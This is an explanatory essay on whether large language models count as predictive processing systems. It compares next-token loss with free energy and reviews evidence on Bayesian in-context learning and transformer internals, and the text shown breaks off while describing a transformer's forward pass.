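# Are large language models predictive processing systems?

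## What would make a language model a predictive processing system?

Predictive processing is a family of theories in neuroscience and philosophy according to which brains perceive, learn and act by minimising prediction error, the mismatch between the sensory input a brain predicts and the input it receives. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Prediction is central to both, and some writers conclude that brains and language models learn in nearly the same way. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander calls learning in the brain a "very close (not exact) analogue" of learning in a language model. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) draws the same parallel for large general-purpose networks as a class.

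How much the parallel shows depends on what "predictive processing" means. Researchers use that term, and three related ones, for claims that differ greatly in scope.

### Perception and action as error reduction

The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. A brain receives only nerve signals and has to work out what in the world caused them. This is difficult because different causes can produce the same signal. For example, a small cup nearby and a large one further away can cast the same image on the retina. Helmholtz concluded that perception is a kind of unconscious inference.

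To make such inferences, a brain needs a generative model, which is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It combines a prior, the probability of each cause before any evidence comes in, with a likelihood, the probability of each observation given a particular cause. Predicting observations from causes is easier than inferring causes from observations. Given a cup on the table, the model predicts what the eyes should register, and the difference between that prediction and the actual signal is the prediction error.

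Wiese and Metzinger (2017), in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, illustrate the method with a teacher who finds an anonymous note on his desk. He asks each suspected pupil to write the same words with their own pen, then compares the ink. Each sample is a prediction of what the note would look like if that pupil had written it, and a match ends the search. The brain's task is harder because the possible causes are endless, so it can't try them one at a time. The teacher's errors only rule out a suspect, whereas the brain's errors must show how to improve its guess.

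Some errors should also count for more than others. The weight given to an error is called its precision, which is the signal's estimated reliability, or formally the inverse of the signal's variance. In a dark kitchen, the eyes are a poor guide to where a cup is, so an error from the fingertips should shift the belief about its location much more than an error from the eyes. According to *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026), how far a belief moves depends on the precision of the senses relative to the precision of the prior belief. Many theorists explain attention in these terms, so that listening for a sound means giving more weight to errors about it.

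Most versions of the theory also arrange the generative model in a hierarchy, in which each level predicts the one below it. Higher levels track things that are larger or change more slowly. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) gives the example of reading, where the meaning of a phrase predicts words, words predict letters, and letters predict the lines and edges that the eye picks up.

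The bolder part of the theory extends the same principle from perception to action. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, gives an example in his interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. He imagines expecting to hold a cup of tea within a few seconds while his hand is still empty. He can remove this prediction error by changing his belief and accepting that he won't be holding a cup, or by changing the world and picking the cup up.

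Vance's *Action Prevents Error* sets out the standard account of the second route. The intention to reach begins as activity high in the motor hierarchy. Lower levels turn it into increasingly detailed predictions of the signals the muscles and joints would send if the arm were already moving. Because the arm has not moved, the actual signals differ from the predicted ones. Motor neurons in the spinal cord detect the mismatch, and a reflex contracts the muscles until the signals match the predictions. On this account, the brain moves the arm by predicting the movement, without ever issuing a command in the ordinary sense.

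This account raises the question of why the brain moves the arm when it could more easily accept that the arm is still. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy posed this puzzle, and Vance develops it. The usual answer is that the arm moves when the prediction has a higher precision than the sensory signal that the arm is still. Vance finds this unconvincing, because during a reach the same pathways would have to predict where the arm should be and also track where it is. The answer is simpler for a few bodily quantities, such as temperature, which is Kulveit's example. Evolution has fixed the temperature an animal expects, so a cold animal cannot learn to expect to be cold, and the error persists until it does something to get warm. Active inference generalises this into prior preferences, a probability distribution over observations that an agent acts to bring about.

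### Four names for claims of different size

The free-energy principle is the widest claim. The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed it, starts from the fact that anything that lasts keeps to a limited range of states. A fish, for example, has to stay in water. *Active inference as a theory of sentient behavior* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2024) calls being out of water a "surprising" state for a fish, meaning a very improbable one for that kind of animal. The claim is only that any such system behaves as though it minimises variational free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than this technical kind of surprise. Friston and Parr write that anything with characteristic states "can be described as if it is engaged in predictive coding".

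Active inference is the extension of predictive processing to action, in which an agent also acts to make its predictions come true. Vance finds that some authors use the term for perception and action together, some for action alone, and some for Friston's specific theory of motor control. The part about action is what matters for a comparison with language models, since predictive processing already covers perception.

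Predictive coding is much narrower than the free-energy principle. The form that matters for brains, hierarchical predictive coding, is an algorithm in which higher levels send predictions down, lower levels send errors up, and activity changes until the errors are small. Predictive processing falls between the two in scope. According to Friston and Parr, the philosopher Andy Clark chose the term in 2013 because he wanted to include action, which predictive coding left out, without accepting all of the free-energy principle.

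These differences determine how much a "yes" would tell us. A language model may well fit the free-energy principle, but so may a great many other things. *Gut consciousness*, a 2026 article about whether the gut has experiences, points out that even a thermostat can be redescribed as minimising prediction error, so a good fit establishes little. The article looks instead for features that separate inference from reflex, such as weighting each signal by its estimated reliability. Sprevak, in *Predictive coding I*, warns against crediting predictive coding with ideas that do not depend on it. A brain could minimise prediction error and learn a generative model of the world using some other algorithm.

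The word "prediction" is also ambiguous. The founding model of predictive coding in the brain, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, dealt with still images. Brette (2026), in *Predictive coding is not a theory of anticipation*, points out that such a model cannot be about what happens next, because a still image does not change. Its "predictions" are guesses about an input that has already arrived. Friston and Parr similarly distinguish predicting the future from predicting what one would see if one knew the causes of one's sensations. Later predictive coding models do handle sequences, so Brette's point does not rule out the comparison with language models. But "both predict the next input" is a poor summary of what language models and predictive coding share, because the original predictive coding model did not predict the next input.

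It is also not settled whether brains work this way. According to Kulveit, the claim that brains predict their sensory input is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but the claim that the same machinery drives action is disputed. Vance notes that a leading account of movement outside predictive processing is optimal feedback control, which holds that the brain does send commands and uses predictions to correct them. A language model could therefore match the theory even if brains turn out not to.

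### How a language model is made and used

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, known as the context, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The network outputs this whole probability distribution, and any single "prediction" is a token that a person or program picks from it.

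Take the context "She picked up the cup of" and treat each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "tea" a probability of 1/2, "coffee" 1/4 and "sugar" 1/8, and spreads the remaining 1/8 over everything else. Surprisal measures how badly the model did once the actual word is known:

surprisal = −log₂(probability the model gave to what occurred)

The surprisal is 1 bit if the next word is "tea", 2 bits if it is "coffee", and 3 bits if it is "sugar". A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits, and a word the model is certain of has a surprisal of zero. The active inference literature calls this same quantity "surprise". Pezzulo and colleagues clarify this in a footnote, since the term has no necessary connection with feeling surprised.

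In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of existing text. At each position, a program computes the surprisal of the token that came next, then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability the network assigns to that token in that context. If the token was "coffee", the adjustment might raise its probability from 0.25 to 0.30 and cut its surprisal from 2 bits to about 1.7. Over many such steps, the average surprisal falls. The result is a base model, a language model that has had no training beyond pretraining.

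During pretraining, the network cannot change the text to match its predictions. Even if it confidently predicts "tea" where the document says "coffee", its next prediction is based on the text with "coffee". Training can therefore reduce prediction error only by revising the model.

A base model continues text, whether or not the continuation helps anyone. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and the updates make highly rated responses more probable. The model is now trained to produce text that scores well rather than to match text that somebody else wrote.

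Using a model means sampling from it. As Filan describes it, the model produces a distribution over possible next tokens, a program draws one token from it and adds that token to the context, and the cycle repeats. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) stresses how much this differs from pretraining, where each step scores one prediction. A paragraph takes many one-step predictions in a row, most of them made from a context that the model has partly written. The weights ordinarily stay fixed. There is also no correct next token to compare the sample with, so there is no prediction error of the kind used in pretraining.

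The last step is to connect the model to something that responds to its output. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, an environment or users, whose responses are added to its input. For example, the model might write a command to run a piece of software. The surrounding program executes the command and adds the resulting error message to the context, so the model's next tokens depend on the effects of its earlier ones.

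### Three questions with separate answers

Asking whether a language model is a predictive processing system involves at least three questions, which Wiese and Metzinger's definition helps separate. They list seven core features of predictive processing, and describe the concept as a cluster rather than something with strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Two of the features, minimising precision-weighted errors and approximating Bayesian inference, concern what the system achieves. Four concern how it is organised: top-down processing, statistical estimates, a hierarchy, and estimates that predict one another. The seventh is control of input through action. A system could have some of these features without the rest.

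**Does the model minimise the same quantity?** Answering yes would require showing that the model's training loss is variational free energy, or becomes it under assumptions that can be stated and checked. Free energy depends on beliefs about hidden causes as well as on surprisal, so it would also require identifying those causes and beliefs in a language model, and specifying when the minimisation happens. Friston and Parr credit Rao and Ballard with separating inference, which updates beliefs about the present situation, from learning, which updates the parameters of the generative model. According to the theory, both reduce prediction error in the brain. A language model's loss drives changes to its weights during training, but that leaves open whether anything inside the trained network minimises an error while it processes text.

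**Does it compute in the same way?** Answering yes requires evidence about the inside of the network. Separate signals would have to carry predictions and errors in opposite directions between levels. The network would have to adjust its internal estimates until the errors shrank, with something playing the role of precision. A shared training objective cannot establish any of this, and Alexander gives a good argument for why in his essay. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, he argues, training a network to predict the next token does not mean that its internal steps look like next-token guessing. He is responding to people who dismiss language models as mere predictors, but the argument applies equally to anyone who infers a common mechanism from a common training target.

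**Does it act to fulfil its predictions?** For the answer to be yes, the model's outputs have to change its later inputs, and the model has to respond to the change. It also has to choose outputs because they would bring the input into line with what it predicts, and to keep the prediction, at least for a while, when the input disagrees. According to *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026), a speaker who predicts the sound of "head" but hears herself say "had" moves her mouth differently until the sound is right. A listener who hears the same mismatch can instead decide that the word was "had".

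Brette thinks this part of the theory risks being empty. Someone who takes an umbrella wants to stay dry, and predicts that she will be dry with it and wet without it. On his view, calling only the first of these "the prediction" that she acts to fulfil just renames her goal. The objection has force, so any test needs a way to know what a system predicts independently of what it goes on to do. This is difficult with language models. Their probabilities can be read directly, but the same distribution is a forecast when the next token comes from someone else and a choice when the model is writing. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) treats the outputs as already being actions, and argues that the main difference from living things is the weak link from those actions back to what the model perceives and learns. Whether base models should be seen this way is disputed.

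The answers may also differ between kinds of language model, so base models, post-trained models and language-model agents should be assessed separately. Reinforcement learning replaces the pretraining objective, which could change the answer about the quantity minimised, but it leaves the network's architecture unchanged. Putting a model in a loop with tools doesn't change its weights or architecture, but it bears on the question of action because the model then receives the results of what it does. For example, it can edit a program, run it and read the error message, whereas the same model gets no such feedback when it answers one query and stops.

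## Is minimising next-token loss the same as minimising free energy?

In a narrow sense, minimising next-token loss is the same as minimising free energy. Variational free energy is surprisal plus a penalty for holding an inaccurate belief about hidden causes, and a language model's training loss is an average surprisal. When the penalty is zero, free energy equals surprisal. How much we can learn from this equality depends on whether a language model has beliefs about hidden causes, and on where the probabilities that define its surprisal come from.

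### The loss is an average surprisal

The number that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss. This is the surprisal of each token given the tokens before it, averaged over the corpus, the whole collection of training text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens, and Σ means the sum over them. The natural logarithm gives surprisal in nats instead of bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the text's surprisal is the sum of its tokens' surprisals. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, a model that predicts one token at a time therefore also defines a probability distribution over whole texts.

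The loss can't normally reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that "tea" follows a certain context three times in four and "coffee" follows it once in four. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.655 nats in that context. The right probabilities would give a loss of 0.562, the lowest possible average. That minimum is the entropy of the text, and the remaining 0.09 or so is the KL divergence of the text's distribution from the model's. Training cannot change the entropy of the text, so lowering the loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence (Kenny, 2026, *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*).

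### What free energy adds

Free energy brings in hidden causes. Write o for the observation, s for its hidden causes, and p(o,s) for the probability that the generative model gives to both together. Write q(s) for the system's current belief about the causes, which is also a probability distribution. Variational free energy is then

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

where E_q means an average over possible causes, weighted by the belief q. The joint probability p(o,s) equals p(o) × p(s|o), the probability of the observation times the exact posterior probability of the causes given that observation. Substituting this, and moving ln p(o) out of the average because it does not depend on s, gives

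F = −ln p(o) + E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) || p(s|o))

The first term is surprisal. The second is zero if the belief matches the exact posterior and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

This is useful when surprisal is too hard to compute. Finding p(o) means adding up p(o,s) over every combination of causes, which Kenny considers obviously intractable for a brain. Computing free energy requires only the joint probability and the belief, so a system can lower it without ever finding p(o). If the belief can take any form, free energy is lowest when the belief equals the exact posterior. If the belief has to come from a simpler family of distributions, free energy is lowest for the member of that family with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

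A toy language with two words, "salt" and "rope", makes this concrete. Half of its documents are about cooking and half are about sailing. Each word in a cooking document is "salt" with probability 0.8, and each word in a sailing document is "salt" with probability 0.2. A document begins with "salt". Before anyone reads it, the probability of that word is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is 0.693 nats. The free energy depends on what the reader then believes about the topic:

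| Belief that the topic is cooking | Surprisal | KL from the posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no update) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (exact posterior) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 (complete certainty) | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

With these numbers, becoming certain gives exactly the same free energy as not updating. The exact posterior also gives the right probability that the next word is "salt" again, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

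The surprisal column never changes, because a belief about the topic cannot change how probable the word was. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) states the general point that perception lowers free energy by bringing the belief closer to the posterior, while surprisal stays fixed until action selects different observations. Learning can also change surprisal, by changing the generative model. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) lists beliefs, model parameters and the world as the things an organism can change to reduce its free energy.

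### Why a language model does not need the bound

A language model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. The total has only one term per vocabulary entry, so developers can compute surprisal exactly and train the model to minimise it directly. The calculation contains no explicit hidden causes and no separate belief about them.

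One can still call the loss a free energy, for example by defining s to have only one possible value, which makes the KL term zero. This is correct but adds nothing, since an upper bound is useful when one cannot calculate the quantity itself, and here one can.

Pretraining and perception therefore reduce different parts of the formula. Pretraining lowers surprisal by changing the weights, whereas perception changes the belief and leaves surprisal the same. The proper counterpart of pretraining is learning, where the parallel Alexander draws in the Astral Codex Ten post is much closer. He says a brain adjusts its synapses towards whatever would have predicted the next piece of sensory data most efficiently.

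Both objectives also minimise a KL divergence, but they are not the same, because the divergences run in opposite directions. Next-token training minimises KL(text || model), which averages over text that actually occurred and heavily penalises a model for giving it a low probability. The KL term in free energy is KL(belief || posterior), which averages over the system's own belief. Kenny's practical reason for the difference is that the first direction suits a target that comes as a set of examples, while the second suits a target too complicated to calculate.

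### Could the belief be implicit?

A network trained on the toy language would learn to give "salt" a probability of 0.5 at the start of a document and 0.68 after one "salt". Inferring the topic gives the same probabilities, although the network's training data has no topic labels.

This is an instance of a well-known theorem, which *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) sets out. The predictor with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss is the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution, which averages the forecasts from every possible hidden cause, weighting each by its posterior probability given the context. The theorem holds for any architecture, but it describes an ideal with unlimited data and capacity. Whether real networks come close to that ideal is an empirical question.

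Much of the research on that question concerns in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The Bayesian account of this ability begins with Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their example, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". They proposed that each training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which a model must infer to predict the document well. The examples in a prompt then let the model infer a concept in the same way:

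p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts.

To test this, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits tokens. Small transformers trained on these documents became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, or when prompts came from concepts outside the original five. We would expect both failures if the network chooses among concepts it has already learned.

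The same experiments show that a model's training loss does not determine how well it infers the concept behind a prompt. On one version of the data, an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one step at a time, had a slightly worse loss than a 12-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but answered more prompts correctly (96% against 81%). Prompts that string together unrelated examples differ from the training documents, so a low average loss on those documents does not guarantee accurate answers to the prompts.

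Agarwal and colleagues ran a stricter test, using tasks whose exact posterior they could calculate. In one task, a network sees pairs from a secret code that matches 20 input symbols one-to-one with 20 output symbols. After ten pairs, ten outputs remain unused, and each should have a probability of 0.1 for the next new input. Memorising codes would not help, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them and the training set had only 100,000. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters came within 0.001 nats of the exact distribution on average. The errors were orders of magnitude larger for simpler networks of similar capacity that had no attention mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to the function the transformer computes from input to output.

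Large pretrained models have done less well. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested models including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-4 on data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. Given 50 flips, a Bayesian predictor has the same forecast for the 51st as for the 70th. If it generates the flips in between itself, it learns nothing new, so its forecast should not drift on average. When the models generated 25 further flips, most passed, but failures became more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test, even over a fairly short run. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also suggested that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, might explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest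 GPT-3 on coin flips. That would make sense, since the theorem about cross-entropy applies only to the pretraining objective.

However, a model can fail an exact test by a small margin. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured how much surprisal the departures from Bayes added. They gave 256 observations to two versions of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, and compared the next prediction with the exact Bayesian one. With two possible symbols, the increase was 0.020 bits for the smaller version and 0.011 for the larger. With four, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. A fair coin flip, by comparison, has a surprisal of 1 bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian answer than to a simple rule that uses the frequencies seen so far, especially with few observations.

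The two sets of results are compatible. Pretraining penalises only surprisal, so it does little to remove inconsistencies that barely affect surprisal. On simple tasks, these models seem to be approximately Bayesian predictors that violate some of the rules an exact Bayesian predictor would satisfy.

The probabilities a model states in its text are distinct from those it assigns to tokens. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to give probabilities for which of eight invented protein classes a sample belonged to, as the results of up to six experiments came in. The prompt contained all the probabilities needed for the calculation. Models that had to answer immediately were far from the correct posterior after a few results. When they could reason in text first, newer models came close to the exact answers. On a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini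 2.5 Pro matched the Bayesian benchmark once it could run code.

This makes language models more useful for scientific work, but it is weak evidence for implicit inference. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and fills in the numbers is doing a calculation, as a person might on paper. A person's ability to do that calculation is little evidence of whether their visual system is Bayesian.

### Outputting probabilities and holding a belief

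All of this evidence concerns outputs, but the free-energy formula applies meaningfully to a language model only if the model's internal states represent a probability distribution over hidden causes. Models built for active inference have such states by design. The distribution that a language model outputs is over tokens, not hidden causes.

The toy language shows why it is hard to tell whether a network has the right kind of state. After any number of words, the odds that the topic is cooking are 4 to the power d, where d is the number of "salt"s minus the number of "rope"s. A network that stored only d could make the best possible predictions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes next-token prediction as extracting from earlier tokens the statistics that matter for later ones, and d is such a statistic here. One could call d a word count or a belief about the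 topic on an unusual scale, and the predictions would be the same either way.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on data from known hidden Markov models. They calculated the belief an ideal observer would have about the hidden state after each sequence, then checked whether a linear formula could recover it from the network's internal activity. For a process with three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal, and the same fractal appeared in the network's activity. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

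Their more important test separates beliefs about the hidden state from next-token predictions. One of their example processes repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1. After seeing "10", the observer has ruled out one position in the cycle and will know the position for certain after one more symbol, but still gives the next symbol a 50% chance of being 1. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a more complicated process with many such cases. Distances between its internal states closely tracked distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and tracked differences in next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The network had kept information about the hidden state that it didn't need for predicting the next token.

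This is good evidence that small transformers can encode beliefs, but it does not settle whether models trained on natural language do. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden Markov model generated the entire language in Shai and colleagues' experiment. To get closer to ordinary text, it proposes having a language model write normally while researchers covertly steer it through eight hidden states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that a language model's internal states form smooth, curved surfaces corresponding to its estimates of a distribution's mean and spread, though again in a toy task. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for beliefs about more abstract features of language and reports promising but preliminary candidates.

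Even if a network clearly encoded a belief, next-token loss would not be a free energy with a working KL term. Suppose a network reads "salt" but its internal belief fails to move from 50/50. Free energy is immediately 0.223 nats higher than it would be with the correct belief. Next-token loss on the first word is unaffected, because the network had already made that prediction. The loss rises only at the second word, where the network gives "salt" a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.68, and the average increase is only 0.066 nats. Training on next-token loss does favour accurate beliefs, but only through the predictions that depend on them.

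### Learning in the weights and inference in context

Shai and colleagues distinguish learning how a process works from working out which state it is currently in. A language model does the first in pretraining, which changes the weights slowly over a vast number of documents. In the toy language, this is how the network would learn that there are two kinds of document and how often each uses "salt". The model does the second within a single context, without changing the weights, as in the move from 0.5 to 0.68 after reading "salt". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the same division, in which a model acquires its range of concepts in pretraining and a prompt later activates some of them.

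In predictive processing, both fast updating and slow learning reduce free energy. In a language model, the loss drives only the slow learning, which builds the ability to do the fast updating into the weights. This resembles amortised inference, in which a trained network maps an observation directly to a belief, but the similarity is in the algorithm, not the objective.

The results of fast updating also last only as long as the context. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, then checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. A model would fail, for example, if it gave a film a higher chance of scoring over 95% than of scoring over 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, failure rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell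 to 10%. They take this to mean that the models can follow the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

The slow process is not fully Bayesian either. Standard pretraining produces a single setting of the weights, not a probability distribution over possible settings. Kenny notes that minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, which is prone to overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data). In Kenny's account of active inference, by contrast, learning is Bayesian inference about the model's parameters. Agarwal and colleagues state explicitly that the posterior in their experiments is over the hidden features of a task, not over the network's weights.

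### Surprising relative to what?

Surprisal depends on a probability distribution, and for a pretrained language model, the corpus determines what that distribution should be. If "rope" became common in cooking documents, further training would raise its probability there and the loss would fall again. Text is bad for the model only in the sense that the model predicts it badly.

Kenny writes that a language model's predictions come from the preceding text and the statistics of natural language. An organism's predictions come from its history and the requirement that its future sensations fit its steady state, the range of sensations it has while its body stays in working order. An animal acts to keep its sensations within that range. In the body temperature example from *Math for AI safety*, the goal distribution is concentrated near 37°C, so a low reading has a high surprisal, and the creature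 dresses more warmly.

A predictor trained on the body temperature records of animals that froze to death would learn to expect 33°C, then 32°C, then 31°C, so its surprisal would stay low as the temperature fell. The same readings would have high and rising surprisal under the distribution of temperatures that a living animal has to maintain. The formula and the data are the same in both cases, but the probabilities come from the training records in the first and from what the animal needs to survive in the second.

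Pretraining can only fit the model to the data, whereas an organism can also act to bring its observations closer to those it prefers. Active inference uses separate distributions for forecasts and preferences, and the expected free energy of a possible course of action depends on how the predicted observations compare with the preferred ones. A freezing animal could predict its own decline perfectly and still have reason to look for shelter. Next-token loss scores a model's predictions but doesn't include preferences over observations. Post-training may give a model something like prior preferences, but only by adding a different objective.

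Kenny still sees a real likeness between how organisms and language models learn. An organism has to discover how its movements will change its sensations, and Kenny finds it hard to see how it could do this except by learning to predict those sensations, much as a language model learns to predict text. Active inference needs an accurate predictor, but it also needs preferred states, which learning to predict does not supply.

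### How much of the identity is mathematics?

The equality between loss and free energy follows from algebra, but it is too general to show that language models resemble brains. It also holds for a table of how often each word in a corpus follows each other word, and nobody would conclude from this that the table perceives anything. Filling in the table by counting minimises average surprisal as far as any such table can, and one can describe this as minimising a free energy that exactly equals surprisal.

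A claim that separates a language model from the table has to specify which hidden causes the model has beliefs about and which internal states encode them. The evidence for such states is good in small networks trained on artificial data but limited for natural language. A claim that extends to active inference would also have to treat the corpus as the set of conditions the model needs to maintain, and nothing in next-token training gives the corpus that role.

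## Does a transformer compute the way predictive coding describes?

A standard transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all large language models, does not compute the way hierarchical predictive coding describes. A predictive coding network starts with an estimate, measures its error and adjusts it until it stops changing. A transformer turns input into output in a fixed number of steps, and nothing in its design measures an error along the way. But training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed, so the design alone can't settle the question. Experiments on trained transformers have found several parts of predictive coding, mostly separately.

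### From errors to a belief

In Rao and Ballard's model of the visual cortex, each level of the hierarchy has value units, which hold its current estimate of what is causing its input, and error units, which hold the difference between those values and the ones predicted by the level above. Predictions travel down and errors travel up. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, whose lead author is also Rao, explains that the network uses each error twice, first for inference and then, more slowly, for learning.

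*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) uses the example of an animal that judges the size of a piece of food from the light it reflects. The numbers here are simpler than Bogacz's, so the sums can be done by hand. Size and brightness are expressed as differences from the average, so an average item scores 0 on both. Before looking, the animal believes the size is 0, with a variance of 1. If it believes the size is μ, it predicts a brightness of 2μ. The signal from its eye also has a variance of 1, and the actual brightness is 3.

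Two errors now pull on the belief. The input error, 3 − 2μ, pulls it towards a size that would explain the brightness. The prior error, 0 − μ, pulls it back towards the average. Each update moves the belief a small step in the direction that reduces the sum of the squared errors. With a step size of 0.1, the rule is

change in μ = 0.1 × [2 × (3 − 2μ) − μ]

The input error counts double because changing the belief by 1 changes the predicted brightness by 2. In general, the network also weights each error by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, but both variances are 1 here.

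| Updates so far | Belief μ | Predicted brightness | Input error | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.0375 |
| Limit | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each update halves the distance to 1.2, where the two pulls cancel. The input error is still 0.6 there, because eliminating it would take a belief of 1.5, too far from what the animal expects of food. In this example, 1.2 is also the mean of the exact posterior. With more complicated relationships, settling finds a most probable value but not the rest of the posterior. In Bogacz's own version, brightness grows with the square of size, and the belief moves from 3 to about 1.6.

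Once the belief μ has settled, the network changes the weight that turned it into a prediction. The change is proportional to the remaining error times the belief, or 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises from 2 to 2.0072, so the same belief will predict a slightly brighter signal next time. The rule is local because the error and the belief are both available at the ends of the connection. This makes it more plausible for real neurons than backpropagation, the standard method of training language models.

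In a taller hierarchy, a prediction from the level above replaces the fixed expectation of 0, and that level keeps adjusting too. Rao and Ballard trained a simulated network like this on patches of natural images, then showed it dark bars. Of the 32 error units they examined, 28 responded much less to a long bar than to a short one. Short edges in natural images are usually parts of longer ones, so the higher level predicted the long bar better. When Rao and Ballard cut the connections from the higher level, the effect disappeared in 23 of the 28 units. Their experiment is a useful standard for evidence about transformers because it shows that a signal shrinks when a prediction improves, and that the prediction causes the signal to shrink.

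### Learning the answer in advance

For any brightness, the animal's belief would settle at 0.4 times that brightness. A network that had learned this rule could answer 1.2 for a brightness of 3 immediately, without predicting the brightness or calculating an error. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) calls the step-by-step method iterative inference, because it searches for a belief afresh with each input. Using the learned rule is amortised inference, which is fast because the network learned during training how to get from an input to a belief.

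Amortised inference is less flexible than iterative inference. Suppose fog raises the variance of the eye's signal from 1 to 4. An animal using iterative inference divides the input error by 4 and settles at 0.75, whereas the learned rule still gives 1.2. An amortised network can handle fog only if its input shows how thick the fog is and the network has learned to adjust its estimate accordingly.

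Brains may well use both a fast upward pass and repeated cycles of refinement. Tschantz and colleagues note that people often recognise what they see within 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for repeated cycles. In their model, the upward pass supplies a first guess, which top-down predictions and errors then refine. The upward pass learns to produce the refined guess directly. A purely feedforward network could therefore resemble the upward pass, but it would lack the top-down refinement that makes the model predictive coding in Rao and Ballard's sense.

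### What happens in a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a transformer from input to output. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. These lists are the starting point of the residual stream, a running record at each position that every layer reads and adds to. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which the record at each position has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers.

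Each layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. In "She picked up the cup of", attention at "of" might give "cup" a weight of 0.7 and share the remaining 0.3 among the other words. It then adds a weighted average of the information at those positions to the record at "of". The feedforward network processes each position separately and adds its result to the record there. The model then calculates its next-token probabilities from the final record at the last position (*Failure by Interference*, 2025).

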